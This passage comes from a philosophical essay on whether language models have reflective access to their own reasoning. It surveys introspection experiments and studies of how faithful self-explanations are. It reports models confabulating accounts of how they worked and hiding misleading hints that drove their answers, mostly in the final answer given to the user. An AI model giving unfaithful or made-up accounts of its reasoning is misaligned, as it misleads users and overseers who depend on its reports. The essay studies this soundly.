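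Sosa's theory of knowledge offers another way to weaken the premise. Sosa compares a belief to an arrow, which can hit the target because of the archer's skill, or because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back. He calls a belief that is true because of the believer's competence animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires a second belief, itself true because of competence, that the first is true because of competence. A chicken-sexer can have animal knowledge of a chick's sex without reflective knowledge of it.

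Grimm considers extending this distinction to understanding. Someone has animal understanding if she can see how one thing depends on another, and reflective understanding if she can also state the reason. A version closer to Sosa's would also require, for reflective understanding, that she competently recognise that she has seen the dependence correctly. Reporter would then have animal understanding of its own reasoning, and would gain reflective understanding once it had good evidence that its reports were accurate. Carrier would not gain reflective understanding by telling its story, because its belief that it had looked back over its steps is not a product of competence. This requirement does not lead to a regress, because the further belief must be competent but the believer need not recognise that it is.

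An internalist may object that this gives up what made the premise attractive, because a person could have reflective understanding without being able to tell that her belief about her own competence was competently formed. But the confabulator shows that some such condition is unavoidable. If we judged reasons only by how things look to the believer, we couldn't distinguish a good reason from an invented one.

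The demand to eliminate reflective luck fails because it would leave nobody with any understanding of the world. Zagzebski's demand that one understand that one understands also fails, unless the second level is something simpler than understanding. If Grimm is right about children, understanding in general does not require a person to be able to state her grounds. Two requirements remain. The first is the modest ban on unanswered reasons for doubt, and the second is that *reflective* understanding requires competent judgement about one's own explanation. From these one can argue that a model without such judgement lacks reflective understanding of its reasoning, but not that it lacks understanding altogether.

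Grimm suspects that the wish for stateable grounds really belongs to wisdom, because people go to the wise for advice, and a wise person who could say nothing would be no help. People also ask language models for advice, so reflective understanding would be useful in a model even if ordinary understanding does not require it. If two of Reporter's accounts conflicted, a user could not find out from Reporter which to trust.

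Sosa also describes a higher level, "knowing full well", at which a person's judgement about her competence guides what she believes. A chicken-sexer at this level would decline to classify a chick if she could tell the light was too poor. A model at this level would explain how it had reached an answer only when it could tell that its explanation drew on the actual computation, and would otherwise say it did not know. Haiku described the school method without expressing any doubt.

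## What reflective access could be in a machine

Reporter's account of its addition depended on its two routes only because the example was set up that way. The second premise of the argument against self-explanations is that real models explain themselves without reflectively accessible grounds. Whether that is true depends on what a model could consult when a user asks how it got 95. There are four candidates: the text in its context window, the activations left over from computing the answer, facts about itself that training has stored in its weights (the numbers that stay fixed once training ends), and general knowledge of how language models work.

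### What a model could consult

The text in the context window is the easiest to use. Haiku can write out the steps of a sum there and correct its answer if they give a different result. This comes close to weighing reasons, so the second premise looks doubtful when the explanation is about arithmetic. But a bare "95" is nearly useless as evidence about the model's own reasoning. A chain of thought would contain more evidence, but anyone can read it. A model that consults one can cite what it finds, but it learns about its reasoning by looking, like a man who reads his old diary to find out why he sold his house.

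Someone reading the conversation does not have the activations, but attention can carry some of them forward to the point where the model writes its explanation. The order of the layers limits this, because attention at each layer reads what earlier positions held at that same layer. Later positions therefore have few layers left in which to pick up a result that forms near the end of the stack. Haiku's two routes combine near the output, so their combination may be harder to recover than the estimate or the last digit. If a model could draw on these activations as information about itself, they would be the best candidate for reflectively accessible grounds. Otherwise they are merely stored, and only a mentalist could count them as grounds.

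A model can have stored knowledge about itself without inspecting its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. A person can know her blood group in much the same way. Such knowledge might support the claim "I usually estimate sums", and a model could cite it. It would support "I estimated this sum" only by inference, and the inference would fail whenever the model did something unusual.

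General knowledge supports a similar inference. A model whose training text included the study of Haiku could reason that language models tend to combine an estimate with a last digit, and that, as a language model, it probably did so here. An accessibilist can accept this as a ground, since the model can state each step and weigh it. But a user could give the same argument without asking the model anything, and Carrier would reach a false conclusion from it, because Carrier does carry. The grounds a model can most easily cite are thus available to anyone, and only the activations would give it something of its own to report about a particular answer.

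### Three definitions of machine introspection

Researchers usually call a model's ability to report on its own states introspection, but they disagree about how much it requires. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately undemanding definition: a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

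Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In one, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and added that it had read the poem aloud several times. It cannot read aloud, and the whole account most plausibly came from what people write about writing. They conclude that this is not introspection.

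The other case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The user sets it, and the model cannot look it up. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro reasoned that its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising, and correctly estimated that its temperature was relatively low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it wrote eccentric prose and denied having such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan count the accurate report as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

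Song and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can judge its temperature without any inside information. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the model in Song and colleagues' experiment generally reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and generally reported a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence judged the temperature just as well. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must be more reliable about itself than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without this limit on computation, hardly anything would qualify, since researchers with enough time and equipment can find out a great deal about a network.

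In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. A model does everything by processing its activations, so it reads its own internal states even when it judges whether a film review is favourable, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore also require second-order computation, which is processing that represents the system's first-order states as such, with a content like "my answer was a guess". They compare this to "reflection" in some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

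They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a quantity inside the network passes a threshold. The rule might be very reliable, and nobody could match its reliability by reading the conversation, but it does not monitor anything as a state of the system. The table applies the three definitions to this rule and the other cases.

| Report | Causal link from state to report | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
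|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, on how it wrote the poem | No | No | No |
| Gemini, on its low temperature | Yes | No | No |
| The threshold rule, on altered activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporter, on how it got 95 | Yes | Yes | The example leaves this open |

None of the definitions mentions grounds. Like Norman the clairvoyant, a model could have a causal link and privileged access without reflectively accessible grounds. Second-order computation comes closer to reflective access, because a thinker who brings a reason to mind has to represent it, not just be influenced by it.

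### Self-prediction and stored preferences

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and found that a model did this better than a different model that had the same information about the first model's behaviour. This looks like privileged access, but as Singh and colleagues point out, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model could succeed by simulating itself. If a user asks whether its next poem about elephants would begin with a vowel, the model can start to compose the poem internally and read off the first letter, without representing its own composing. Similarly, a man can predict whether he would find a joke funny by imagining hearing it and seeing whether he laughs. He will usually be right, without learning anything about why he would laugh.

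Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested models' reports about something more like a reason. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented people, each choosing among things of one type, such as refrigerators or holidays. Every option had five numerical attributes, and the researchers randomly assigned each person five weights that set how much each attribute counted for or against an option. The models saw choices that followed from these weights but never saw the weights.

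In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the weightings that drove the choices at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weightings had not been among those examples. Common sense about what people want cannot explain the result, because the reports of models without the first round of training bore almost no relation to the weightings. The models also could not have worked out their weightings from their earlier choices, which were not in the context window.

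Reports of this kind may still come from stored self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues note that training could have given the models a fact about each set of preferences, which they then retrieve, without their monitoring any decision as they make it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked for a connection inside the network between choosing and reporting. They repeated the training with open models, including Qwen3-32B, whose internals anyone can examine. (One of the invented people is Gregor Samsa, who needs a washing machine.)

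Early in Qwen3-32B's training, its choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only about 0.25. At that point, like a naïve chicken-sexer, it could choose well but not say what it was going by. Later the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had included no reports. To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in whether their reports were accurate. They measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of what each model had newly learned. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used those parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

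Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference sits early enough in the network for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, a smaller model with 40 layers reported its preferences badly after ordinary training, but much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The measure of overlap cannot show whether a single model reports accurately, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters fall partly in the same range. Atkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that an accurate reporter with little overlap might be a "correct confabulator", as Carrier is.

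### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the study of Haiku's addition, tested whether models can report their current internal states, as opposed to standing facts about themselves such as preferences. He counts a report as showing introspective awareness if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must not pass through the model's own written output. And the model must have registered the state internally before describing it. The last condition excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because someone is stimulating the part of the network that makes that word more likely.

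Lindsey used a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary text to get a pattern representing capital letters. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

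When Lindsey injected a concept at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named it in about 20% of trials. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that much of what they add may be confabulated, such as the remark that the thought felt "overly intense". He also says he has only indirect evidence for the condition about internal registration. The study dates from around October 2025, when Anthropic published *Signs of introspection in large language models*, so its models are more than a year old.

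Other work suggests that the ability depends heavily on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection held up across many different prompts and was strongest when the model spoke in the assistant role it had learned in later training. The paper also cites a study by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to detect injections. The model caught up to 95.5% of them, correctly named 71.2% of concepts it had not met in training, and raised no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller trained model that could do the same for new concepts, such as "volcano". These results count against any version of the second premise on which models *cannot* report their activations. Singh and colleagues reply that such training may install a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. This hardly matters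 for assessing a trained model's reports on that task, but it does mean that success at detecting injected concepts is no evidence that a model has access to the steps it uses to work out a sum.

Without special training, models seem to detect more than they can identify. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could often tell that something was wrong but could not reliably tell what. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as apples, and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. The models are like someone who hears a smoke alarm and says the fire is in the kitchen because fires often start there. The alarm is a good reason to believe there is a fire but no reason to believe it is in the kitchen, although the person may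 state both in the same confident sentence.

Singh and colleagues question whether even the detection concerns the model's own states. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model could succeed by responding to any oddness. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it. They tested 32 concepts, from apples to vagueness, on several open models, because researchers outside Anthropic cannot alter Claude's activations.

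When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen strongly favoured "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also did fairly well with two answers and failed with three.

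The two-answer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt does change the model's state and "injection" was the only answer that reflected this. The three-answer result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that these models cannot identify the source of a disturbance. But Singh and colleagues grant that a genuine monitor could represent its states without any information about their origin. Someone with a tune stuck in her head may not know whether she heard it or made it up, but she is still aware of the tune. The experiment therefore removes the apparent evidence that the models represent their own states, and leaves open whether they do.

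### Tests in which the text gives nothing away

Singh and colleagues raise a different problem for experiments that ask a model to predict labels based on its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences about good and bad conduct, such as someone telling a crying baby that they love or hate her. They labelled each sentence according to the activations it produced in a model, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The models did well. But labels that follow the activations may also follow the meaning of the sentences, and a model can then learn them like any other classification. When Singh and colleagues broke this connection by basing the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, accuracy fell almost to what a model would achieve by always choosing the more common label.

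They found a similar shortcut in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). There, the models had to report how strongly a stored belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, competed inside them with a contrary claim in the prompt, such as that it is Rome. For Llama-3-70B, a simple classifier given only the network's initial representations of "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, assigned the strength of the stored belief to the right one of three categories 50% of the time. The model itself was right 46% of the time. The success of such input-only classifiers shows that the models didn't need access to their own states to perform as they did, though it doesn't prove that they lacked it.

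Aoki and colleagues gave a model a task in which the text of the conversation could not help it. They based the task on neurofeedback, in which a person watches a signal computed from her brain activity, such as the size of a circle, and learns to change it without being told what it measures. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score. It was not told that the score came from a classifier applied to its activations, which scored, for example, how positive in tone they were. Someone reading the conversation would see the same sentence 50 times, each followed by a number, and could not tell what the numbers measured.

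The experiment included 120 comparisons across four open models, three sets of sentences, five layers and two measures. In 45 of them, rewarding a feature moved the model in the right direction by a statistically significant amount. But the effects were small, and more than half of the significant results came from the sentences chosen for their tone. In one example from that set, the activations became more positive over the 50 turns even when the scores were random. To succeed on this test, a model would have to use information that no reader of the text has. Failure is weaker evidence about access, because a model might be able to detect a state without being able to change it, just as an anxious man may know that he is anxious and still be unable to calm down.

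The largest negative result is in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), a preprint that reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight fairly small open models. Ferrara altered one part of a model's computation, for example by scaling its activations at some layer, while the model worked on an ordinary test question. He then asked the model whether its computation had changed. For comparison, he included runs with no alteration and runs with random alterations, and he showed the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model. He measured the probability that an altered run would get a higher score for "something changed" than an unaltered one. The result was about 0.5007, and guessing would give 0.5.

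In the two models Ferrara studied most closely, a simple classifier could nevertheless tell from the activations whether he had altered them, with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75% in the other. A model he had trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer to the question but reported less confidence in that answer when its activations had been altered, with a score of 0.647.

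This is almost a laboratory version of the dispute between mentalists and accessibilists. The state was in the model, and other parts of the network could have used it, but the model did not use it in its answers. The result calls for some caution, because a model that always answers "no" will score 0.5 whatever it has access to, and the required answer format may have encouraged such habits. Most of the alterations also had no content that a model could have named. These differences, and the size of the models, may explain why Ferrara did not find the evidence of access that Lindsey did. His results still support the second premise for ordinary small models, and the trained model shows that engineers can remove the defect.

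### Whether there is a subject to introspect

Even a model that passed all these tests might not satisfy Daria Zakharova, who argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection yields self-knowledge, which requires a subject who persists while examining its own states. She thinks a language model's persona is like a fictional character whose diary is full of convincing self-examination, though no one is there to examine anything. Following Jonathan Birch, she points out that separate machines may process successive steps of one conversation, and that only a written record, which the model rereads at each step, connects those steps. In a person, by contrast, earlier memories, beliefs and intentions directly cause later ones.

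The claim about the written record goes too far, because attention also carries activations forward from the answer to the explanation. If the provider has discarded these, the same network can compute them again from the same text. This internal causal connection is much more limited than human memory, but it exists. If Zakharova is right anyway, a model's account of its earlier reasoning is more like history than recollection, since whatever writes the explanation is not what gave the answer. That would count against self-knowledge, but not against understanding why 36 and 59 make 95, which requires no memory of oneself.

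Zakharova allows that a subject might exist for only a moment, and argues separately against that case. A person who feels hungry can be wrong that it is hunger, but she cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Gemini's judgement about its temperature lacks this immunity, because it would have reasoned the same way about another model's text. The objection succeeds against that example, as Song and colleagues' objection did. It has much less force against concept injection, where no text reveals the concept and the activations belong to the model that is reporting. The error that models made in the gaslight experiment was about who had caused their state, not whose state it was.

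Her last objection is that the light definition covers too much. Many systems monitor themselves, including a laptop that slows down when it overheats, and calling this introspection makes the word trivial. Singh and colleagues' requirement of second-order computation would exclude the laptop, as long as nothing in it represents the temperature as a state of the laptop.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest in *Introspective Machines* that models may become better at introspection than people, because they may come to have better theories of how minds work. They reject five objections to this idea: that training text contains no direct route to self-knowledge, that stored knowledge is static while mental states change, that later training distorts what models say about themselves, that models deny having an inner life, and that they only mimic language.

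Researchers have now trained models to report states that no text describes, which supports the first of these points. The suggestion about theories of mind is less convincing. A good theory helps only if it is about the right kind of mind and the thinker has evidence to apply it to. Haiku's theory of addition was very good, but it failed the first condition because it described how schoolchildren add.

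### From a state to a reason

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it did not belong. When asked to explain the word, the model said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, and the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. Among results from models not trained to do this, it is some of the best evidence that a model can consult its earlier states when it explains itself.

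But the second answer was wrong about why the word was there. Lindsey had put the word there himself. The model drew on a state it really was in, but wrongly treated that state as the source of the word.

To know that its estimate was a reason for answering 95, Haiku would need to represent the estimate, recognise that it contributed to the answer, and see how it combined with the last digit. Experiments with injected concepts test at most whether a model can represent a state. An injected thought about volcanoes is not the model's reason for anything, so even a model that detected every injection might be unable to say why it gave any of its answers.

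The case of the invented shoppers comes closer to reflective access. If a model correctly reports that noise counted heavily when it chose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, it has named a factor that influenced its choice. But the report describes what generally influences its choices. On a particular occasion, the model might have chosen a washing machine because it was first in the list, and still cited noise because of a stored fact about its preferences. Whether models explain their decisions accurately is a separate question that requires different experiments.

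Singh and colleagues suggest that a state which really represents the model's own processing should be useful to the model as information, for instance in deciding when to hedge. Engineers could also test for this by making Haiku's estimate much rougher without changing the text or the last-digit route. If the model had access to its reason, it would become less sure of the 9 in 95 but remain sure of the 5, and it could say why, whereas a model that merely detected the change might say that something felt odd.

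## How accurate and how stable self-explanations are

A model that can detect a change in its activations may still be wrong about why it gave an answer. To find out whether self-explanations are true only by luck, we need evidence about how models explain their actual decisions, and most of that evidence comes from studies of how often self-explanations are faithful.

A model can explain most of its decisions correctly by luck. Suppose a model assesses patients for heart disease and always gives blood pressure as the deciding factor. If blood pressure decided 90 of 100 verdicts, the model explained those 90 correctly. But, like Carrier, it would have given the same explanation whatever had decided them. To test for luck, a researcher has to change what drives the decision and see whether the explanation changes too. A model's explanations are stable, as the term is used here, if they would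 still be true had its reasoning been somewhat different.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

In one common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue in the prompt, such as a line suggesting that the answer is A. If the model answers A only when the cue is there, the cue influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models rarely mentioned such influences. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues reported a similar failure in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

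*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeats the test on 12 newer reasoning models and examines 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place. The answers therefore left out the hint about two-thirds of the time. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

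These models failed differently from Haiku, which gave no sign of having any information about its two routes. They had usually written the relevant fact in their chain of thought, so it was in their context window when they left it out of their answers. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in nearly 88% of cases, although mentioning a hint is less than saying that it decided the answer.

Explanations that wrongly leave out the hint suggest that some true explanations may be true only by luck. Suppose one of these models answers a chemistry question without any hint and correctly says that it relied on a fact about acids. If it would have cited the same fact after following a hint, its explanation could easily have been false. How easily depends on how common such hints are. Users often mention what they think the answer is, so the prompt could easily have contained one.

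By Strevens's standard, the hint belongs in the explanation because it made the difference between answering A and answering B. Every explanation leaves something out, but one that mentions only the chemistry also gives a false impression of what the answer depended on.

The test works only on models that follow hints. A model that ignores every hint has nothing to acknowledge, so its good record would not show whether its explanations are faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that the failures the test relies on disappear as models improve, and quotes Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning.

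### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

A counterfactual self-explanation is a model's account of how the input would have had to differ for it to answer differently. It answers one of the "what if things had been different" questions that Grimm connects with understanding. Researchers can check it by making the change and asking the model again in a new conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne's summary of a 2025 paper written with colleagues, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A model predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks what would have made it predict low risk. Suppose the prediction changes at 110. A blood pressure of 80 is then a valid answer, because the model would predict low risk, but the clinician learns little from it about where the prediction changes. The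 best answer is 110, because it requires the smallest change in blood pressure.

Finding the smallest change is hard in ordinary prose, because there are too many ways to edit a sentence. The researchers therefore used three simple datasets in which a few values describe each case. They collected each model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed, and then asked it for counterfactuals.

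All seven models did badly, and the best did only marginally better than the weaker ones. When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, nearly all of the answers were valid, but they often changed the case much more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually suggested one that was too small. A clinician who trusted such an answer might prescribe a drug to lower the man's blood pressure slightly, expecting the model to reclassify him, and find that it did not.

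The valid but oversized answers are not true by luck. Almost any assessor that treats high blood pressure as a danger would drop the high-risk verdict at a reading of 80, so the claim would have remained true if the model had drawn its line somewhere else. But it is safe from error only because it contains so little information about this particular model. The smallest-change answers are more informative but usually false, and when one is valid, the model's poor record suggests that it could easily have been wrong.

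Mayne reports that the models did not try to predict their own responses while working on the task, and that instructing them to do so made almost no difference. He suggests that training requires a model to represent the outside world but does little to make it represent its own decisions. He is less sure that this holds for training on long tasks, where representing its own strengths might help a model plan.

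In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared counterfactuals with extractive self-explanations, in which a model picks out the parts of the input that mattered most to its answer. They tested models of widely different sizes on three classification tasks. The extractive explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully or accurately follow the models' decisions. Randl and colleagues conclude that such an explanation is the model's "guess", based on its training data. This puts the model close to Carrier's position, since such a guess is right only where the model happens to decide as people would expect.

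The counterfactuals in that study did not always change the prediction either. Randl and colleagues addressed this by having the model produce many varied candidates, testing each one, and keeping those that worked. If one candidate in five works and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries a model will need.

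A counterfactual that passes such a check is not true by luck, because the check would have rejected a false one. But anyone with access to the model could run the check. The model produces guesses and learns which one is right by experimenting on itself, much as a person might find out which food gives her a headache by giving up one food at a time.

How well self-explanations work also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), a smaller study, found that when the two larger models classified film reviews as positive or negative, counterfactuals changed the prediction in at least 94% of cases. Counterfactuals worked less well on the study's other task. The study also revealed a flaw in one test of extractive explanations, which hides the words an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. Hiding an entire review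 changed the answer only half the time, because the model still had to choose between positive and negative, so even a perfect explanation could have failed the test.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of size among ten models from two older families. With each doubling in size, a model's edits changed its own prediction 12 percentage points more often. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Mayne's finding that better models hardly improved. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review would alter most readers' verdict, so a larger model may succeed at this because it knows more about language. Finding the smallest change to a patient's blood pressure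 that would alter a model's prediction requires information about where that model's prediction switches.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the reasons for their prediction before making the edit. The resulting explanations looked better, because the edits were smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they were less faithful, because the edits changed the prediction less often.

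### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with Mayne as one of its two lead authors, reaches a more favourable conclusion using a different measure. It starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model calls a man healthy and explains that he is young, the observer should expect a different verdict on an otherwise identical man who is much older.

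The measure compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose an observer sees the model's verdicts on 100 patients and has to predict its verdict on a slightly different patient in each case. Without explanations, she gets 70 right. With them, she gets 79 right. The explanations have added nine correct predictions out of a possible 30, so the score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

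(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, or 30%.

A score of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they misled the observer on balance.

The study applied this measure to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two respects. Every model's explanations helped, scoring between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averaged across models, the score was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

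Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The study estimated that an observer who always predicted a model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

An explanation might help the observer even if it contains nothing specific to the model that gave it. To test this, the study replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

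| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did, and the differences are too consistent to attribute to chance. The study takes them as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what an observer learned was what any competent model would have said in support of the same verdict.

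When models have the same reasons, a standard explanation is usually true, and not mainly by luck. If nearly all models treat chest pain during exercise as a sign of heart disease, a model that says it does this could not easily have been wrong. But a standard explanation fails when a model's reasons are unusual. The small advantage of models' own explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is the better guide to whether models notice when their reasons are unusual.

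The study also found that explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models it lists. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle supports driving on in both cases, so it doesn't explain why the model's choice changed.

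The overall pattern, unlike that example, does not suggest that models are concealing a bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were most likely to make an explanation misleading, while changes in sex, race and age made no noticeable difference. The study concludes that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter to the task.

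These tests use tidy records with a few known features, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from odd responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

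Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that translate activations into words would help another model predict the effects of such edits. None helped more than reading the conversation alone. The output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but rarely a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found such a statement for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. So even an accurate list of the ideas active in a network leaves out much of what an explanation needs.

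### Training models to explain their decisions

The models in most of these studies had no special training in explaining themselves. The experiment with invented shoppers in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows what such training can add. Each shopper prefers the option with the higher weighted total, so a weight of −60 for ceiling height means a higher ceiling counts against a flat.

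Because these preferences were random, a model that repeated what people usually want would have been right about their direction only about half the time. The design therefore removes the main source of Carrier's luck. By squared correlation, the reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights before training in self-explanation and more than half afterwards. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models had before the researchers added new ones.

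These reports tracked differences between shoppers, but they do not show what happens when a model's way of deciding changes after it has learned to explain itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions containing a hint and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They used these answers to train the model to say correctly how its answer would change if the hint were removed. During this training, they penalised the model for departing from its original answers.

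The penalty reduced changes in the model's behaviour but did not prevent them. By the end, some of the explanations in the training data no longer described what the model did. For example, it might originally have answered A with the hint and B without it, but now answer B both times. If it had only memorised descriptions of its old behaviour, it would still say that removing the hint would change its answer.

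The model usually described its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour. On test questions where the old and new explanations differed and the model gave one of the two, it gave the new one 79% of the time. It did so 82% of the time when judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when saying whether it would refuse a request if the user had not claimed a certain role. The researchers had never trained it on explanations of these changes. They call the effect introspective coupling.

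Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's explanations and behaviour. The copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, about 10 percentage points below the changed model's accuracy in explaining itself.

In another experiment, researchers copied activations from one question into the model while it worked on another, then measured how much this changed its answer and its explanation. Alterations that had a large effect on the answer also tended to have a large effect on the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Carrier would fail this kind of test, because interfering with its carrying would leave its report unchanged.

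The coupling also held for behaviour the model learned later. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions in an invented vocabulary, without training it to explain those answers. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to these questions and 79.8% of its answers to new nonsense questions. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers explained them only at chance level.

Coupling does not always occur. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. When the researchers corrupted some of the training explanations, coupling appeared if at least about 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60%. Yet it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with the original Qwen on only 53% of examples, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Guo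 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully explain when coupling occurs.

The original model, given only a few examples, explained itself correctly in 14% to 18% of cases. Guessing should do better than that on two of the three tasks, which had only two possible verdicts. The model may have had trouble with the form of the question as well as with explaining its own behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer.

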